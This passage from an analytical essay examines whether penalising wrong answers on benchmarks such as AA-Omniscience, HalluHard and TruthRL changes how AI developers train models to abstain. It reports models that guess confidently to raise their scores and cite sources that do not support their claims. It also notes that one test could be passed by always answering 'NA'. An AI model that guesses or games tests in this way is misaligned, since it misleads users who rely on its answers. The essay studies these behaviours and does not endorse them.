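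| Claude Opus 5.5 | Nov 2026* | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | at most 53% |
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | 56% | 39% | 5% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apr 2026 | 55% | 22% | 22% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Nov 2026* | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Nov 2026* | at most 48% | about 2% or more | about half or more | 4% |

(The first three percentages are shares of all questions, and "no answer" includes partial answers. Rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding. An asterisk marks results on a revised set of questions. The accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro comes from a listing of March 2026, and the figures for GPT-6 Astra assume a net score of 43, its score one effort setting lower.)

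Google's models changed the most. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%, which The Decoder reported was no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* gives 91% for the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. The rate then fell to 50% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro at 56% accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 55%, so the improvement apparently didn't come from greater knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained on about an additional sixth of the questions, and nearly all of these extra abstentions seem to have replaced errors. That is a better result than in most of the experiments with ternary rewards, in which small models also lost many correct answers.

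In the newest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and gets only about one question in twenty wrong. Gemini 4 Argon hallucinates even less, but its net score isn't among the top three, the lowest of which is 46. Argon must therefore answer at most about 48% of the questions correctly and leave roughly half or more without a full answer. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Carbon scores higher by answering more questions.

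The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models rose before it fell. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy it had yet measured, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's net score was 14 points higher than GPT-5.4's, mostly because it answered more questions correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate was higher, at 92%. The rate first fell with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, to 51%, and Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that the improvement did not reduce accuracy.

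GPT-5.1, an earlier OpenAI model released about a week before AA-Omniscience, was already more cautious. Its net score was 2, according to the newsletter *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. No model at the benchmark's launch was more than 39% accurate, so GPT-5.1 got at most about 37% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore roughly 60% or lower, well below GPT-5's 81%. (The Decoder gives 81% for GPT-5.1 too, but with a net score of 2 this would require 46% accuracy.) So OpenAI had reduced guessing before the benchmark was public, and it released models that guessed more after the benchmark had joined the index.

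At launch, Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates, and the small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest of all, at 26% or 28% (the launch post gives both figures). Anthropic's rates later rose. The newsletter *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts Opus 5 at 50%, up 14 points on an earlier Opus model, and the published accuracy and net score of Claude Fable 5.1 imply a rate of about 73%.

A higher hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean a worse model. Fable 5.1 left far fewer questions unanswered than Opus 4.7. Its share of correct answers was about 21 percentage points higher, and its share of wrong answers was only 4 points higher. Fable 5.1 therefore scores higher unless the penalty for an error is more than about five times the credit for a correct answer. Its hallucination rate is twice as high mainly because the rate's denominator excludes correct answers, and Fable 5.1 answers so many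 questions correctly that few remain. The remaining questions are probably the hardest, and it usually guesses on them.

Between November 2025 and autumn 2026, the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 49% to about 19% for OpenAI's models, from 31% to at most 18% for Anthropic's, and from 39% to 5% for Google's. A user who asks similar questions would get fewer false answers from the newer models. But on questions they can't answer correctly, some models from April would give false answers less often than some from September.

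These comparisons are only approximate. Artificial Analysis has used three different language models as graders since November 2025, switching in January and August 2026. When it revised the benchmark, it removed all the questions it had published and many that had become too easy, and corrected or added others, leaving only 3,000. Most models score lower on the revised version, so the results with an asterisk aren't directly comparable with the rest. The firm also ran Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 with a fallback model, which may have affected their results. Individual listings can be wrong too. In March 2026 Claude 4.1 Opus had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 0%, but four months earlier it had been listed at 48%. These problems could account for differences of a few points, but hardly for a fall from 88% to 50% or from 92% to 51%.

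### Longer answers and web search

AA-Omniscience consists of short questions that models must answer without looking anything up. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark by researchers in Switzerland and Germany, is closer to ordinary use. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and a second language model, playing the user, asks two follow-up questions. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source it refers to doesn't exist or doesn't support it. Because the checks apply to claims rather than questions, the rates aren't comparable with those of AA-Omniscience.

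The best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still hallucinated about 30% of the time, compared with about 60% without search. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking also hallucinated less with search, at 38.2% compared with 53.8% without. Search therefore halved the rate for Opus 4.5 without any change to its weights, its training rewards or the scoring.

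With search, the models gave few bad references but still often made claims that their sources didn't support. On the research questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search had bad references in 6.4% of cases and unsupported content in 51.6%. Unsupported content is hard for a reader to notice when the link works and the source is real, and benchmarks of short questions don't measure it.

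Models that reason before answering generally hallucinated less than those that don't, though DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary chat model. More reasoning didn't reliably lower the rate further. It led to longer answers, with more claims that could be wrong. Size was a more consistent advantage. Without search, the hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5. For the Claude models, it was 79.5% for Haiku, 65.6% for Sonnet and 60% for Opus.

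Errors also accumulated during a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the false references from the first turn came up again later, since the prompt includes the model's earlier answers. The exception was programming, where later turns had fewer hallucinations, possibly because the requests became narrower.

The researchers also asked models 350 short questions to find out when they abstain. The models tended to decline questions about made-up things, but they often invented answers about real but obscure ones, such as rarely cited papers or works in local galleries. The researchers suggest that a model has seen fragments of text about an obscure subject, enough to prompt an answer but not a correct one. This fits the finding from the theory of pretraining that rare facts are the difficult ones. It also adds to the doubt about whether the refusals Shi and colleagues taught their models would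 extend to questions that somebody else could answer.

HalluHard dates from February 2026, so its results don't cover the large changes on AA-Omniscience later that year. But it does show that a developer's models could improve considerably on short factual questions and still make up much of what they attribute to their sources.

### Did the scoring cause the changes?

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best candidate for a model that changed because of the scoring. Its hallucination rate fell sharply soon after AA-Omniscience was added to the Intelligence Index, while its accuracy stayed the same. More knowledge therefore can't explain the fall, and neither can web search, which the benchmark doesn't allow. Google must have changed how readily the model answers. It could have done this through the training reward, examples of abstention in the training data or some other method. We can't tell from the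 scores whether Google was responding to AA-Omniscience, its own tests or customer complaints.

Differences between the companies in training methods and priorities seem to have mattered more than the new benchmark, AA-Omniscience, at least in the first half-year. Google's hallucination rate fell after January 2026, OpenAI's rose until the summer, and Anthropic's fell and then rose, although all three companies were measured on the same index. Anthropic's models were also already the most cautious before AA-Omniscience existed, so the benchmark can't have caused that caution.

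Developers can also raise their net score without teaching a model to abstain. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI's net score rose by about 30 points, as correct answers increased by 18 percentage points and errors fell by 12. Abstentions also fell, from 12% to 6%, so all of the improvement came from getting more questions right. A developer that looks only at its net score could reasonably regard this as success, even though the model became slightly more likely to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it couldn't give the right one.

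GPT-5.5 is the clearest evidence that publishing a penalised score is not enough to change models. OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis access to the model before its release, so it evidently cared somewhat about the firm's results. Yet it released the model with a hallucination rate of 86%, five months after the benchmark's launch and more than seven months after its own researchers explained why such scores were needed.

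But the penalty had little effect on OpenAI's ranking at the time. GPT-5.5 entered the Intelligence Index in first place, with a three-point lead. A supporter of rescoring could say that the reform hadn't really happened yet, because accuracy and task completion still decided most of the ranking. Kalai and colleagues had predicted this result if only a few tests penalised errors and many others stayed binary. A critic could answer that a penalised score in one of the best-known rankings is about as much reform as anyone can expect, and that it didn't stop OpenAI's next model from guessing even more.

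The critic's reply would be stronger if OpenAI had tried to raise this score and failed. Nothing in the record indicates that it did before GPT-6 Astra, whose hallucination rate was little more than half that of its predecessor. This suggests that OpenAI could train a more cautious model of this quality once it made caution enough of a priority, although the benchmark may not have been the reason. Better evidence would have to come from the developers, for example a record showing that they rejected a training method because it lowered accuracy and later adopted it because the index had changed.

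## Can either change work without the other?

Suppose a chatbot gives a false date for somebody's birthday. The right date may have been missing from its training text. Later training may have made the model more likely to name a date than to say "I don't know". The developer may have trained it that way to score well on tests that give no credit for "I don't know". All three explanations can be true at once, and much of the argument about "the cause" of hallucination comes from using one word for the origin of an error, its direct cause in training, and the incentive behind that training.

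If the date had appeared many times in the training text, the model would probably have given it correctly. If training had favoured abstaining on such questions, the model would have said it didn't know. But if the incentive had disappeared the day after the model's release, the model would still have given the same false date, and only later models could have been different.

Some critics think only the origin of hallucinations matters. In *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, Abbott argues that language models learn to produce fluent text, not true statements, so nobody should expect them to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Abbott compares them to a 3D printer that makes detailed objects but can't judge whether they are fit for a purpose, and says penalising confident errors is inconsistent with the goal of training.

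This is a fair description of pretraining, in which nobody labels statements as true or false. But during reinforcement learning a verifier supplies those labels, and small models have learned from them to withhold many of their wrong answers. The printer comparison also underrates pretraining, because a well-calibrated pretrained model already has some information about which answers are doubtful.

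### From a benchmark to an answer

A change in scoring affects users only after several steps. The table lists each step and the changes that act on it.

| Step | What happens | Changes that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark to target | Developers decide which scores to aim for | Error penalties, open rubrics, leaderboard weights |
| Target to reward | Developers write the reward and choose the training questions | Ternary and calibration rewards, unanswerable problems |
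| Reward to weights | The training algorithm updates the model | KARL's two stages, RLEC's removal of the division |
| Weights to answer | The model responds to a prompt | Stated thresholds, consistency checks, web search |

Evaluations can also influence models more directly, since a developer with several finished versions of a model can release the one with the best score. A diagram by Kalai and colleagues emphasises this selection, showing a training stage that aims to reduce hallucination followed by an evaluation and selection stage that rewards guessing. The experiments with binary rewards don't fit that diagram well, because the models in them learned to guess during training. Better scoring could quickly remove the guessing if most of it comes from selection, but if it comes from the reward, developers have to change the reward too.

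In their post for OpenAI, Kalai and colleagues write that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". This is literally true, since today's chatbots would still invent the same birthdays if every leaderboard shut down. But they also write that if the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses, "models will keep learning to guess". This second statement leaves out the developers, who choose the rewards and examples that models learn from, perhaps with the scoreboards in mind.

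The two statements differ less when developers also train on a benchmark, as some do with GSM8K, because they can use its new scoring in the training reward.

### The four combinations

In the TruthRL experiments, Wei and colleagues trained the same Llama model once with a binary reward (the old kind) and once with a ternary reward (the new kind). The table shows how each version scored under the old and new evaluations, in points per hundred questions, with documents in the prompt. The old evaluation gives a point for each correct answer, and the new one also subtracts a point for each error.

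| Reward used in training | Old evaluation | New evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Old (binary) | 52.2 | 4.5 |
| New (ternary) | 44.4 | 25.6 |

With the old reward and the old evaluation, the model learns to answer every question. Almost half of its answers are wrong, but its accuracy would be the same if it had abstained on those questions. A developer who relies on accuracy would therefore miss the problem and release this version.

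Changing only the evaluation lowers the same model's score to 4.5 but doesn't change its weights. Without retraining the model, the developer can still tell it how the scoring works, add a procedure that runs when it answers, or release a different model.

In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, stating a penalty of 1 and adding the consistency check together recovered more than half of the points that GPT-5 lost to errors, and between about a third and a half for the other three models. The check should also help with a model that never abstains, as long as its wrong answers vary, because the system writes "I don't know" for it.

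Choosing a different model can reduce hallucinations even more, without any new training. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers asked 57 models to classify 200 microbes with invented names, and told them they could answer "NA" for an unknown species. The models made up a classification in about 34% of all cases, but the rate ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Switching models works only if someone has already trained one that rarely makes up answers.

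Changing only the reward works technically, since the ternary-trained Llama makes less than half as many errors. But its accuracy also drops by 7.8 points, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would keep the version that guesses.

If both the training rewards and the evaluation change, the more cautious version scores 21 points higher, and the developer has a good reason to release it. The evaluation's penalty could be much smaller than 1 point per error. The cautious version gives 7.8 fewer correct answers per hundred questions and 28.9 fewer wrong ones, so any penalty above about 0.27 points per error would reverse the ranking if it applied to every question.

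Some confident falsehoods would probably survive both changes. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a newsletter article, gives the example of an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon due to operate on his injured son says "he is my son", because the surgeon is the boy's mother. In a changed version the mother dies, so the surgeon is the father, but models have suggested that the boy had a second mother. A model that mistakes a new question for a familiar one may be too confident to abstain, even when abstaining is allowed. A penalty for wrong answers would apply to the error, but training would correct it only if it included similar questions.

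### Would developers change the rewards themselves?

A supporter of rescoring could accept all this and still say that rescoring is enough, because developers who want to do well under the new scoring will change their training rewards without being told to. This works only if the score matters commercially, resembles real use, and is hard to raise without making the model more honest.

The commercial condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a test that rewards abstaining may be only a small part of an index. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. If the two Llama versions repeated their TruthRL results on that part, the cautious version would gain about 2.5 points on the index over the one that guesses. But the index lists no credit for abstaining in the other 85%. If caution lowered scores there by more than about 3 points on average, the version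 that guesses would still score higher overall. A developer could avoid this by teaching caution only on factual questions.

The Algorithmic Bridge asks why companies competing for customers would adopt a scoring system that draws attention to their own models' flaws. An independent firm can publish such scores without the companies' consent, as Artificial Analysis has done, but nobody can make customers care about the scores.

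The microbe study illustrates how a test can fail to resemble real use. gpt-5-nano made up the fewest classifications of all 57 models, but it hallucinated more often than the full GPT-5 in HalluHard's longer conversations. A developer's model could do very well on invented names and still give users little benefit.

Longer tasks are also harder to score this way. Erik Velldal, a professor of informatics at the University of Oslo, thinks credit for "I don't know" could reduce hallucinations if developers made it part of how they evaluate models during training. But in Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* he says it is much harder to see how this would work when people ask for an essay or a summary. The article also mentions a test, reported by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, in which language models answered questions about the news. In that test, 45% of the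 answers had significant errors, including invented news stories with fake links. A benchmark of isolated facts wouldn't necessarily push developers to fix such errors.

It is easy to pass the microbe test without being honest. All 200 names were invented, so a program that always answered "NA" would get a perfect score. A fairer test would mix in real species, including obscure ones.

Kalai and colleagues say that accuracy-based tests keep language models "always in exam mode", and they want models to distinguish exams from ordinary conversations, as students do. But with open rubrics, a model that can make this distinction could also learn to be careful only in exams, so the evaluation would also need questions that state no penalty.

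### Can a developer change the rewards alone?

Models trained to be cautious usually score lower on accuracy under the old evaluations. A loss of accuracy doesn't always prevent a release, however. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 even though both models lost some accuracy by abstaining. Claude Opus 4.5 lost nine points on SimpleQA this way. It's unclear from the scores whether a changed reward made either model cautious.

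Storchan's *IA : le modèle économique de ChatGPT repose sur les hallucinations* provides weaker evidence. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 scored 51%, but the later GPT-5.2 scored 39% and GPT-5.4 scored 45%. Over the same period, OpenAI's models improved at harder work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, GPT-5 scored 41.8% and GPT-5.2 scored 57.7%. Storchan attributes the drop in factual accuracy to web search, which gives models less need to memorise facts, rather than to honesty. Accuracy alone also can't show whether the later models replaced correct answers with abstentions or errors.

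Still, OpenAI evidently was willing to release a main model with lower factual accuracy in exchange for other gains. It therefore seems less likely that losing a few points on one factual benchmark would stop a developer from adopting a method that prevents many errors. Kalai and colleagues write that lower accuracy "impedes adoption", which seems about right, since it may slow adoption without stopping it.

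How much lost accuracy impedes adoption of a new training reward depends on the task. In the experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues, a penalty of 1 barely reduced accuracy on competition mathematics but greatly reduced it on medical questions. A developer could therefore change the reward for mathematics with little effect on leaderboard scores. Accuracy falls most on factual questions, where users most need the change.

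Competition makes it harder for a developer to change its training rewards alone, because every customer can look up the resulting loss of accuracy, while few will notice the lower error rate unless somebody measures and publishes it. Buyers who run their own tests, as a hospital or a law firm might, would notice anyway. For everyone else, a published error rate makes the benefit of the new reward visible, even if that rate counts for little in the main ranking.

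### Would users accept a more cautious model?

Both reforms assume that people will keep using a model that more often admits ignorance. Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, doubts this. He argued in The Conversation, according to Science Norway, that OpenAI's proposal could make a model begin roughly a third of its responses with "I don't know", and that users "would likely abandon such systems rapidly". A news report from the journal Science quotes him as saying, "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product" (reposted on Slashdot by sciencehabit, in *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*).

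If Xing is right, the market gives developers a separate incentive against cautious models, and changing the leaderboards would not remove it. Developers would drop a cautious model that was losing users, whether a training reward or a prompt had made it cautious.

In ordinary use, a model that abstains only when it should would probably do so on less than a third of requests. Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of SimpleQA, but that benchmark includes obscure questions, such as the years in which Antonio de Padua María Severino López de Santa Anna y Pérez de Lebrón was vice president. People also ask chatbots to draft letters and explain things, and many of those requests give a model no reason to abstain.

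Velldal replies to Xing that people want clear answers, "but not if they're wrong". He would prefer a model that admits it doesn't know, though he adds that a model that keeps declining for fear of being wrong wouldn't be very useful either. Velldal and Xing are both giving opinions about what users would do. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to more or less cautious versions of a chatbot and comparing how many in each group still used it months later. Immediate ratings would be a poor substitute, because someone who asks for a birthday often can't tell that the answer is false.

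The result would probably vary by customer. Confident answers are little use to a lawyer who has to check them all, and lecture notes by Kalai and colleagues cite a case where a judge fined lawyers for a court filing full of errors. The Algorithmic Bridge expects a chatbot that people could trust by default to be far more valuable than today's. But someone chatting for entertainment may well prefer a confident guess.

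Another objection is that estimating uncertainty takes computing power. An ordinary chatbot writes one answer, while the consistency check needs two answers and a judgement. Kalai and colleagues report that their SimpleQA experiment cost $2,778.56, mainly because the models reasoned at length. The experiment used four models and five versions of each of the 4,326 questions, so each checked question cost about three cents, including the grading. Storchan estimates that at least 550 million people use AI every day. If each of them asked one such question, and half the cost per question paid for the check, the check would cost about $8 million a day at those prices.

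Kalai and colleagues point out that being calibrated requires much less computation than being accurate. A small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident it should be. This is a good argument that a model doesn't have to be large to be honest. But the consistency check still takes just as much computation, and most models know some of the answer, so they have to work out their confidence.

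Training can avoid much of this cost. A model that has learned when to abstain writes a single response, so the developer pays for the extra computation mostly during training rather than for every question. A developer whose model does badly on a benchmark that penalises errors might start with a consistency check, because it requires no retraining. If the model has hundreds of millions of users, the developer would then have a financial reason to change the reward as well.
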